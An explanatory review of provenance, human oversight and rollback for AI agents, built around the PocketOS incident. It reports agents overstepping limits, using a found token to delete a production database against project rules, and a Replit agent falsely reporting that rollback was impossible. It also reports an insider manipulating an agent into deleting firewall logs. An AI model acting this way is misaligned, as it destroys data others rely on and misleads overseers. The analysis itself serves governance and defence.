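# Provenance, human oversight and rollback as requirements for deploying autonomous AI agents

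## AI agents at work and the three requirements

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through other software and reads the results before choosing again. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some agents change cloud servers or send payments, often without a person approving each step. A growing literature, most of it from 2025 and 2026, holds that an organisation should give an agent such work only if people can trace its actions back to where they came from (provenance), intervene in time (human oversight), and reverse or repair the damage when an action goes wrong (rollback).

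### How an agent acts

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software puts it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a next move, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts over. By the paper's definition, a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. The paper calls the software that runs the loop the harness, and the software that adds tools, memory and planning aids the scaffold. Because the two do one job together, "harness" can refer to both, meaning everything around the model that supplies its tools, permissions, memory, checks and records.

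A tool call is one request from the agent to another program. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, built about as simple an agent as can do real work. Their harness gives the model three tools: one runs a statement against a database, one lists what the database contains, and one files a report. For one of their ordinary tasks, marking order 42 as shipped, the harness sends the model the request and a description of the tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, perhaps a query to look up the order. The harness reads that text, passes the query to the database and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes an update statement, which the harness runs to change the order. The loop ends when the model files its report, or after 15 turns or 10 minutes.

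The model only writes text, which the harness turns into an event, so the model never touches the database itself. Restrictions on an agent therefore sit in the instructions the model reads, in the harness, or in the program that receives the tool call. Instructions only make some outputs more likely, whereas the harness and the receiving program can block a call outright. A gate is an automatic check outside the model that can block a call in this way. An approval point is a place in the task where the agent must wait for a person's decision. An agent's autonomy level is how much its deployer permits it to do without a person, regardless of what it is capable of.

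Agents raise questions that chatbots mostly do not. If a chatbot suggests a bad command, a person has to read it, copy it and run it, and may decide to stop at any of those steps. An agent's harness can run the same command immediately, and the next turn of the loop builds on the result. If the command changes a record, other people may rely on that record before anyone notices. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, for the finding that agent failures are distinctively risky because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

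### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes separately from the live, or production, data. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

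The agent's login details did not work. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an access token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. The token belonged to PocketOS's account with Railway, the cloud company that hosted its data. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but it also gave authority over everything else in the account, including the deletion of volumes, the storage units that hold databases. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume that held the production database. Railway's programming interface carried out the request without requiring confirmation, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared as well.

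All this took nine seconds. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he watched it happen on his computer, and then his phone filled with texts because systems were going down.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database but still in the payment system, which kept billing them. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. News outlets in several countries covered the story, including Euronews in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

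Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the Sunday, and both men said the data was restored 30 minutes later, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's own statement, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer had "all their data" again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also reported a recovery "apparently in full". Railway keeps backups that customers set up themselves and offsite "disaster backups" that it makes for everyone in case a data centre fails. The agent's request had set off a cascade of deletions that made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab specified which kind of backup supplied the data, but Kaya and colleagues credit the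 provider's own.

Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens were available, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. By either account, PocketOS had unknowingly left a token with access to its production data in its code.

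Much of this problem is not new, since a careless script with the same token would have wiped the same volume. But somebody has to write a script, and nobody at PocketOS wrote this command or asked for it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested how far such failures depend on the agent's surroundings. They rebuilt reported incidents offline, nearly always beside a control copy that lacked only the hazard the report blamed, and ran current models on both. One rebuild follows a July 2025 case in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything (Nolan, 2025, *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure*). In the rebuild, the software's tests used the same database as the live site. Models that ran the tests to check their work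 wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, but wiped none in the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database.

Across all 108 rebuilds, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The harm therefore depends on the hazard being present, and even then the agent usually avoids it. A deployer who knows of a hazard can often remove it, but PocketOS did not know of its hazard.

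Agents can also do harm without an attacker. Wang and colleagues collected 199 agent incidents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Seventy-two did harm in practice rather than in a researcher's demonstration or a developer's own evaluation, and 62 of those involved no attacker. These counts rise with press attention and the number of agents in use, so they do not give a failure rate. Headlines can also be wrong about the cause. One reported that an agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

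### The people and organisations involved

The developer builds the agent or a main part of it. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic built the model and Cursor's maker built the harness. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here PocketOS. The user gives the agent its task. A reviewer approves or rejects proposed actions, or examines the record afterwards, and nobody filled that role during the nine seconds. Affected third parties take no part in the agent's work but bear some of its effects. Here they were the rental firms and the drivers at their counters. Railway fits none of these roles, but it ran the system that received the tool call and so had more power over the outcome than anyone else.

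Insurers also separate the deployer's own losses from other parties' losses. For the PocketOS incident, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) distinguishes the company's own loss of data and revenue from its possible liability for its customers' losses. That liability depends on what PocketOS promised customers in its contracts.

In a small firm, one person may deploy, use and review an agent, but in a large firm these roles are spread across different people. James Cook, a consultant at IBM, gave Aquino the example of an agent that explains the parental leave policy to an employee, works out eligibility, suggests a plan and files the request. If the agent makes a mistake, the personnel department, the IT department, the compliance team and the owner of the leave process could each assume that someone else is responsible for the agent.

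### Three questions about one deletion

Crane ended his post with five demands: confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations and environments, backups stored separately from the data they protect, published commitments on recovery, and enforcement outside the model's instructions. These cover authority, intervention and repair. He did not ask for a better record of what the agent did, although the argument that followed was largely about that.

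**Provenance** is the set of recorded relations that show where each of an agent's actions and claims came from, including who authorised an action and on what basis the agent took it. At PocketOS, Railway's system received a valid token and carried out the agent's request as it would have for a routine script, but no person had decided on deleting the volume. Crane's project rules, which he later showed on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. The agent therefore had technical permission but not authorisation, and a log that shows only a valid token is not enough to distinguish the two.

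The best-known evidence of an agent's basis for acting is weak. When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, it produced a "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The model composed this explanation afterwards, in response to the question. ServiceNow sells controls for agents, but it is right to warn that such an explanation may have no causal connection with what happened. The trace, the raw record of what an agent read, called, received and produced during a run, is better evidence. In Kaya and colleagues' database experiments with small open models, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

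The two better-known meanings of "provenance" are watermarking, which hides a signal in text or images so that people can recognise them as machine-made, and the origin of a model's training data. Neither would have helped Crane, because everybody already knew that a machine had written the command, and a full inventory of Claude's training data would not show how a token for web domains came to be used to delete a database.

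**Human oversight** means arrangements that let a person understand, approve, stop or correct what an agent does. Crane was at his screen, but that alone does not count as oversight. Turning off "Auto-run mode" in Cursor makes the agent ask before every terminal command, according to a reply in the user forum thread *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*. Neither Crane nor Railway said which setting PocketOS used. An approval request might not have been enough, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits that did not show it was a production volume.

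Legal accountability is a separate matter. Aquino reports that Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, holds that only human beings can be accountable for what an AI system produces. Accepting this view does not give anyone the means to stop an agent. Accountability determines who answers for harm after it occurs, and that person may never have had a chance to prevent it.

**Could it be reversed?** Rollback is the general term for returning to an earlier state or repairing the effects of an action. Software teams also use the word for replacing a new version of a program or model with the previous one. That may prevent the next mistake, but going back to an older version of Claude would not have restored the reservations.

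Whether the PocketOS deletion could be reversed depended on how the request reached Railway. A person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that made the same request through the older interface had no such window until Abdelwahab announced that Railway had extended the delay to that interface. Crane also had no way to find out for two days whether the data still existed. In the Replit case, Kaya and colleagues recount, the agent wrongly told the user that rollback was impossible, and the platform's rollback then restored the data.

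Recovering the data did not undo everything, because the rental firms had already spent their Saturday on emergency manual work. Some effects can at most be compensated for, through a further action that offsets the harm, such as a refund. An action is irreversible when its effect can be neither undone nor offset at acceptable cost.

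## The surveys and what they found

Much of the case for these requirements comes from reviews of published work on agents. Four surveys from 2026 give counts of what that work contains, a fifth review makes a mainly qualitative argument, and an index covers 30 agent products. Broadly, they find that researchers and companies describe what agents can do in much more detail than how to stop them or repair their mistakes. However, nearly all the counts are of documents, which can omit controls that a product has.

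### Research on memory and records

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) asked how the information an agent keeps from earlier sessions affects what it does later, and whether people can repair that information when it is wrong. The information might be a user's preference, a login or a list of unfinished tasks. They call an agent "always-on" if it relies on such information, even if it runs only once a day. The term excludes agents that run nonstop but wipe everything between requests. The stored information matters for rollback because an error in it can outlast the session that caused it and lead to bad actions much later.

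The team began with 97 works, mainly recent surveys of agents and their memory, and added the rest in fifteen rounds of searching. Two rounds on mainstream memory research and benchmarks added 147. Eight more rounds covered rollback, authority, deletion and related subjects, partly in computer systems research unrelated to agent memory, and added 171. The last five added only 20. The final corpus contained 435 works, nearly all from between 2023 and June 2026.

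Ding and colleagues then labelled each work with the stages of handling information it dealt with, from a list of ten. A work could have several labels. Retrieving information came up in 269 works and writing it in 200, but auditing came up in 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in only 27. They also labelled which of six properties of stored information each work addressed. Provenance was fairly common, at 153 works. Authority, meaning what permits a piece of information to influence an action, was the least common, at 72. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone bad, or what resources recovery required.

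The figure of 27 is less exact than it looks. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first coder's labels. The two agreed on 82% of the decisions about stages, but most works lack most labels, so two people would often agree by accident. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The coders' kappa for stages was 0.58, which Ding and colleagues call moderate. It implies a chance agreement of about 57%. At least one coder used the rollback label on 19 works, and both used it on only 11 of those.

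The 27 works also cover three kinds of rollback: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. PocketOS needed the third kind. Ding and colleagues did not count it separately, but they say it is rarer than the total of 27 suggests.

They rely only on the direction of the result, since no plausible relabelling would close the tenfold gap between retrieval and rollback. The gap partly reflects how they searched, because a corpus that starts from surveys of agent memory will contain a lot about retrieval. Eight rounds of searching for rollback and related subjects also found little about rollback, which is better evidence that it is understudied. The share of works featuring forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, but the share featuring rollback stayed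 below 10%.

Provenance has more research behind it, but little of that research covers an agent's whole run. This is the main finding of *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that rebuilt the agent incidents. They studied what connects an agent's answer or action to the evidence and steps behind it. They started from fifteen works and followed citations backwards and forwards until nothing new met their criteria, ending with 71. To qualify, a work had to record, link, restrict or test the intermediate steps of a run, or provide a foundation for research that does. They sorted the works by six features, including what each one traces and why, and defined nine kinds of relation that a record can hold.

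The surveys report three gaps, each supported by different evidence. One is that few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses for it, such as checking claims, finding faults and recovering from them. The evidence is a table that lists only each system's main purpose, so the authors say that integration is limited, not that no system achieves it. The only system listed under recovery is Reflexion, which keeps notes on failed attempts to improve the next one but would not restore a deleted database.

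The second gap is in testing. Wang and colleagues rated six families of benchmarks on seven abilities and gave each family the rating of its best member. Even with this generous rule, no family scored as strong on provenance relations or on recovery, and none of the 25 entries in their catalogue tested the whole chain from evidence to repair. Ding and colleagues noticed a similar gap in OSWorld and AndroidWorld, two benchmarks in which agents operate computers and phones. Both check whether a task ended in the right state, but not whether the agent could take back a message or a purchase.

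The third gap is that descriptions of these systems hardly ever mention a tamper-evident record. This omission is weaker evidence than a failed test, because developers may have added such a record without writing about it.

Wang and colleagues screened the works together, without a second independent coder, and did not record how many they rejected. Seventeen of the 71 works are preprints without peer review. These are concentrated in runtime enforcement and monitoring, where Wang and colleagues see the sharpest gaps, so they advise more caution about those areas than about research on whether sources support an agent's claims.

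In *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*, a review in *Computers, Materials & Continua*, Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026) argue that an organisation can defend letting an agent take consequential actions only if the agent's decisions are auditable. This requires a linked record of the evidence the agent used, how it reached its decision and what happened afterwards. They searched the platforms of major academic publishers and, for each work, examined the type of decision, the controls, the records and the method of evaluation.

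Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou decided against a systematic review because research communities use different terms and many papers omit details needed for comparison, such as the agent's permissions, the checks performed and how long traces were kept. They treat these omissions as real weaknesses. This is fair when assessing whether a reader can judge a claim of autonomy, but an omission doesn't show that the control was missing. They also acknowledge that their selection of works may be biased.

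Some reviews, such as the unreviewed preprint *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), have no corpus to examine. The preprint recommends provenance, human approval, tamper-evident logs and rollback, much as the other reviews do. But its abstract describes it as a draft that still needs the author's own database search and screening log, and its methods section suggests a search query without reporting any results. Its agreement with the other reviews therefore adds an opinion but no evidence about how common these controls are.

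### Agents in network and IT operations

Agents that help run computer networks and cloud services may start by reading logs and later change live settings. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) asked whether safeguards keep pace as organisations give these agents more power.

The survey searched 16 sources, from academic databases to standards bodies, and found 4,886 records. It removed 1,972 duplicates and excluded 2,319 records based on their titles and abstracts. Ten of the remaining texts could not be obtained in full, and it excluded another 394 after a full reading. That left 191 records, including six other surveys kept for comparison, so the evidence base is 185. A June 2026 version had 181 records. An audit then removed 14, and an update that ran to 28 August added 18.

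This survey is useful because it grades each record by what it can show about an agent built on a language model. Only 28 of the 185 records test a language model, or an agent built on one, on a network or IT task. Another 95 concern mechanisms from network and IT operations that may not involve a language model at all, 53 come from other fields, and nine are standards or official guidance. For example, a program that checks whether a configuration change would cut off part of a network could make a good gate, but its existence does not show that any agent has worked safely behind it.

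Of the 28 direct records, eight are benchmarks, four are frameworks or models and three are safety evaluations, which leaves 13 systems that do operational work. Eight of these only read and analyse information, and the other five can draft changes or carry out limited ones. For six of the eight read-only systems, the evidence came from real operations, such as production incidents or deployment reports. This was true of only one of the five that can draft or make changes, and the other four ran in test environments. There is therefore less evidence from real use for systems that can make changes, where safeguards matter most.

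None of the 13 evaluations covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back. None demonstrated an independently assessed rollback mechanism. Bilal and colleagues call this a "capability–assurance gap" and propose a contract that ties each level of authority to the safeguards it requires.

This is probably the most relevant count in any of the surveys for a deployer who is about to let an agent change live systems. But 13 systems is a small number, and the authors decline to turn the counts into rates for the field. They discussed borderline cases, but nobody independently coded the records a second time. They also point out that companies describe some of the agents they run only in engineering reports or product documents, or not at all.

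### Public documentation

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) asked what an outsider can learn about an agent's safeguards from public documents. They audited 46 research papers and 17 other sources, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents that describe the harness in detail, so the 63 are not a representative sample.

One coder judged whether each document showed a given function. Tool mediation, meaning the tools and systems through which the agent acts, was clearly present in 40 documents, and traces were clearly present in 37. Six documents clearly showed an approval point before a consequential action, four clearly showed validation by something independent of the agent, and two clearly showed recovery. Only one clearly showed a way for people to contest an action, and it was a general framework for designing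 AI that people can challenge, not a description of an agent.

The coder could also mark a function as partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. "Partial" was by far the most common verdict on approval points, validation and recovery, so the small numbers do not mean that the other documents ignored the subject. A partial verdict meant that the document showed a mechanism but did not explain how it would work as a safeguard. A statement that a human is "in the loop" counted as partial unless the document made clear when the person steps in and for which actions. Snapshots of a code repository counted as partial evidence of recovery because they can restore files but cannot recall a notification already sent.

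The coder marked 40 documents as partial on approval points, 36 on independent validation, 38 on recovery and 28 on contesting an action, and marked only two to four as absent on each. If partial counts as present, the totals are 55 for tool mediation and 60 for traces, compared with 46 for approval points, 40 for validation, 40 for recovery and 29 for contesting an action. The safeguards still have lower totals, but the ratio of tool mediation to recovery falls from 20:1 to less than 1.5:1. The headline result therefore depends heavily on where one person drew the line between present and partial.

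How Shi and DiFranzo chose documents also widens the gap. They included only documents that showed at least one mechanism standing between the model and its actions. This requirement favours tool mediation over recovery, which a document did not have to mention.

The type of document also matters, because a paper that introduces a benchmark has little reason to explain how a customer can complain. The authors therefore looked at the 17 non-research sources separately and found the same pattern. Tool mediation was clearly present in 11 of them and traces in nine. Approval points, independent validation and a way to contest an action were each clearly present in one, and recovery in none. The sample is small, and only six of the 17 are technical documentation. A keyword search gave a similar result, with a mean hit rate of 0.49 for terms about tools and traces and 0.11 for terms about approval,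 validation, rollback and appeal. The authors note that this shows only which words people use.

Thirty documents clearly distinguished riskier actions or situations from safer ones, but only six clearly placed an approval point before the action. This suggests that the writers often recognised a danger without specifying where the agent must stop. Thirty documents also clearly showed effects on third parties, such as customers or colleagues, who are in the same position as the car rental firms in the PocketOS case.

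### Products on the market

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products instead of papers and records what their developers disclose. It has 45 fields for each of 30 agents, which were chosen from 95 candidates as widely used or otherwise significant, and describes them as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools (including Claude Code), five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms for automating work inside companies. The index excludes tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot.

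Seven authors did the annotation, each taking a group of fields, and at least one other annotator reviewed every answer. The annotators disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 fields. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% replied and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The authors used public information and tried some interfaces but did not test how the agents behave.

Ten products provide detailed traces of the agent's actions along with its visible reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach a limit. For many of the company platforms, it was unclear whether customers can monitor individual runs.

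Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some company platforms, a customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which is drastic when only one agent is misbehaving.

When agents ask for approval depends on the type of product. Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products have a "watch mode" in which a person can follow critical actions live. A separate count lists five products whose users cannot easily step in once the agent has started. A product can have one of these controls without another. For example, HubSpot Breeze has no documented stop control but requires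 approval for actions by default. Agents that start automatically can run without that approval.

Developers disclose less about safety. They publish no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and there is no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 are empty. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight of its safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each have information in only one. Few developers publish a safety report on the agent itself, rather than on the model inside it. The index names four products with such a report in its findings but gives the total as two in one of its case studies.

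Staufer and colleagues use "none found" when they found no public information about a feature and "none" when they confirmed that it does not exist. Their findings include no count for rollback, so a deployer can learn something from the index about records and oversight but almost nothing about whether a product can undo its actions.

### The designs and findings compared

| Source | Material | Who did the coding | Main findings | Main limits |
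|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions | One coding pass; a second coder checked 236 works blind | Retrieval in 269, audit in 88, rollback in 27 | Starts from memory research; coders often differed on rollback |
| Wang and colleagues | 71 works found through citations from 15 seeds | The authors jointly | No benchmark tests the full provenance chain; few reports of tamper-evident records | Depends on the seeds; no independent second coder |
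| Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou | Mainly peer-reviewed work on agents in operations | A structured scheme applied by judgement | Many papers omit permissions, checks and rollback | Not systematic; possible selection bias |
| Bilal and colleagues | 185 records on network and IT operations | The authors, without independent duplication | 13 operational systems, none with independently assessed rollback | Few systems; misses undisclosed company work |
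| Shi and DiFranzo | 63 public documents | One main coder | Traces clear in 37, approval points in 6, recovery in 2 | Chosen for detail; many verdicts of "partial" |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 products, 45 fields each | Seven annotators, with review of every answer | 20 document a stop control; 25 disclose no internal safety results | Public information only; no testing; no rollback count |

### How much the counts can support

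The counts are good evidence that researchers publish less about recovery than about what agents can do. Several teams found this using different material and definitions. Ding and colleagues expected rollback to be rare and properly tested that expectation by searching especially hard for it. But the surveys cover some of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be. AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, appears in three of them, and other well-known benchmarks also recur.

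The counts cannot show what share of deployed agents lack a control, because the 63 documents are not a random sample of agents in use. Two of them clearly describe recovery, which does not mean that 3% of agents can recover. Documents can also omit controls that exist or describe controls that fail. At PocketOS, the data was restored from a backup the customer could not see, and the written rule against destructive commands did not work.

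Coding errors matter most where the counts are smallest. If a second coder moved two documents from partial to present, the recovery count in the audit by Shi and DiFranzo would double, but the same change would hardly affect the count of 40 for tool mediation. Such a change is quite possible, given how often the two coders of *Always-On Agents* disagreed about rollback. The index's much lower disagreement rate, 37 in 1,350 fields, is not comparable because its reviewers checked answers that a colleague had already written, and many of the fields are simple facts such as a price or release date.

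Bilal and colleagues found no independent assessment of rollback for any of the 13 systems. This problem affects that finding less, because the finding is about evidence rather than whether a feature exists. Some of the systems may roll back perfectly well, but a deployer would still have no independent test to rely on.

Ten of the 30 products in the index have no documented way to pause or stop them. Some may well have such a control, but customers will not be able to use it in an emergency if they cannot find it.

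## What official guidance and law require

The main official guidance on AI agents dates from 2026 and is voluntary. A Singapore regulator, six cyber security agencies and an international meeting of researchers, companies and officials have each set out what an organisation should have in place before relying on an agent. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but lawmakers wrote it before agents were in wide use, and the duties that matter most here do not apply until December 2027. Most of these texts cover records and human oversight in detail, but cover reversing an agent's actions much less. The surveys found the same imbalance in research.

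### Singapore's framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the country's framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry (MDDI) described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, with humans "ultimately accountable". The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current text, version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework tells organisations what they "should" or "could" do and sets no penalties.

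The framework has four dimensions. In the first, an organisation assesses the risks of a proposed use and limits what the agent can access. In the second, it decides which people are accountable for the agent and where they must approve its actions. The third covers technical controls, testing and monitoring, and the fourth covers the information and training that users need.

On provenance, IMDA wants every agent to have its own identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and to have a person, department or supervising agent that is accountable for it. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and what authority that user delegated. The authority should be narrow, limited in time and no greater than the user's own. A token like the one at PocketOS, which gives full control of an account to any program that finds it, meets none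 of these conditions.

IMDA also asks organisations to ensure that nobody can delete the record of an agent's failures. It prioritises logging risky activities, such as database updates and financial transactions, but otherwise lets organisations decide what to log. Their choice should depend on whether they want to intervene during a run, find faults or carry out audits later.

The rules on human approval are more exact. IMDA names four situations in which an organisation should consider an approval point:

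- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

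IMDA counts payments as irreversible, although a refund can offset many of them. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for the riskiest actions the reviewer may have to write down a reason. If no reviewer can be reached, the system should refuse the action. Organisations should track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, because few rejections or very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving without looking. Few rejections may also mean that the agent is good, so the rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself.

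Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, is one of the framework's case studies. It reads files without asking, and a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session. Approval for a terminal command can be permanent for a project or for that command. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, for instance when someone has approved fetching a web page and the agent adds an instruction that writes a file. Permanent approval reduces interruptions, but the user then relies on CodeBuddy to recognise dangerous commands.

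IMDA uses reversibility mainly to decide how much freedom an agent should have. A wrongly scheduled meeting is easy to move, but an email to a customer is hard to take back, and a sale may create obligations to other people. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, applied this idea to its own IT support. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes and updates to live systems.

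Dayos describes the first group as fully reversible. That is doubtful for access requests, because withdrawing access from the wrong person does not undo what they have already read. The case study shows how a company can sort its requests, but it gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the company sorted them correctly.

IMDA says little about repair. It advises organisations to have ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and to consider "termination and fallback solutions" for catastrophic failures. Neither restores a deleted record, so an organisation could follow this advice and still have no tested way to undo what its agent did.

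### The six-agency guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, with separate advice for those who develop, sell and operate agents. A disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice, so it creates no new duties.

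The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs.
- **Design and configuration:** the system is set up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it.
- **Structure:** a failure spreads through connected agents and tools.
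- **Accountability:** people cannot work out what caused an action.

The agencies describe a scenario in which these risks combine. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider doesn't have permission to delete the logs, but the agent does, so it carries out both requests and destroys evidence. The agencies therefore recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted.

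In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its job. Besides an accurate record of which agent acted, people need to know where the request came from and who gave the agent its authority. The agencies therefore ask for "recorded grant chains" whenever one agent delegates to another. They also want a readable record of which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved. They warn that full logs can be huge and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find.

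The advice on oversight calls for live monitoring, a way to interrupt the agent and approval before important decisions during the task, then auditing and reversibility afterwards. System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when it needs approval. The agencies list system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records among the actions that need a person's approval. They would accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but for high-stakes actions they want a human's approval as well.

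These instructions are somewhat at odds with the guidance's opening advice to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An organisation that followed this advice would rarely need approval for a high-stakes action. The agencies probably expect many organisations not to follow it, or expect that an agent given a low-risk task may come across something more dangerous, as the one at PocketOS did.

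In their conclusion, the agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". Reversibility is not on that list, but in the next sentence they advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. The priority is clear, but the practical advice is limited. The agencies recommend rollback to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours", which means restoring an earlier version of the agent. They also mention rolling back an agent's autonomy after failures. Neither measure repairs what an agent has already done. The agencies ask for reversibility after a task but do not explain how to provide it.

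### Ten principles from an international meeting

At the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, AI companies and officials agreed on ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Each principle comes with advice for developers and deployers, and some also include advice for cloud providers. The principles are not binding, and the findings are presented as exploratory.

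Three of the principles concern provenance. Traceable identity means people can establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. Auditability means they can reconstruct and verify the agent's actions. Legibility means people can also understand those actions, since a complete log may still be incomprehensible.

Principle 8, interruptibility, goes further on rollback than the other texts. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which could be the deployer, the platform or both, is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects there. In the PocketOS case, this would have given Railway some responsibility for restoring the data, because only Railway could reach the surviving backups. The principle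 sets no deadline for restoring data and does not cover what to do about effects that have already reached other people.

Under Principle 10, human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, because nobody can approve every step of a long task. These points should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People can approve actions beforehand, watch the agent and step in, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help. As an agent proves reliable, its deployer can give it more autonomy by relaxing the approval requirements.

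The principle sets no threshold for reliability, and a clean record supports less than it may appear to. Suppose that an agent has completed *n* similar actions without a serious error, and that each action had the same independent probability *p* of one. The highest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, so after 300 actions without a serious error, a serious error rate of 1% is still plausible. That may be acceptable for drafting replies but not for deleting customer records. A new model, tool or type of task also changes *p*, so the earlier record may no longer apply. Relaxing approval is easier to defend for actions that the deployer can reverse, because the next error will do less harm.

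The principles broadly agree with the Singapore framework and the six-agency guidance, but this agreement is not independent confirmation. IMDA helped organise the meeting, and the participants drew on both documents when writing the principles.

### The EU AI Act

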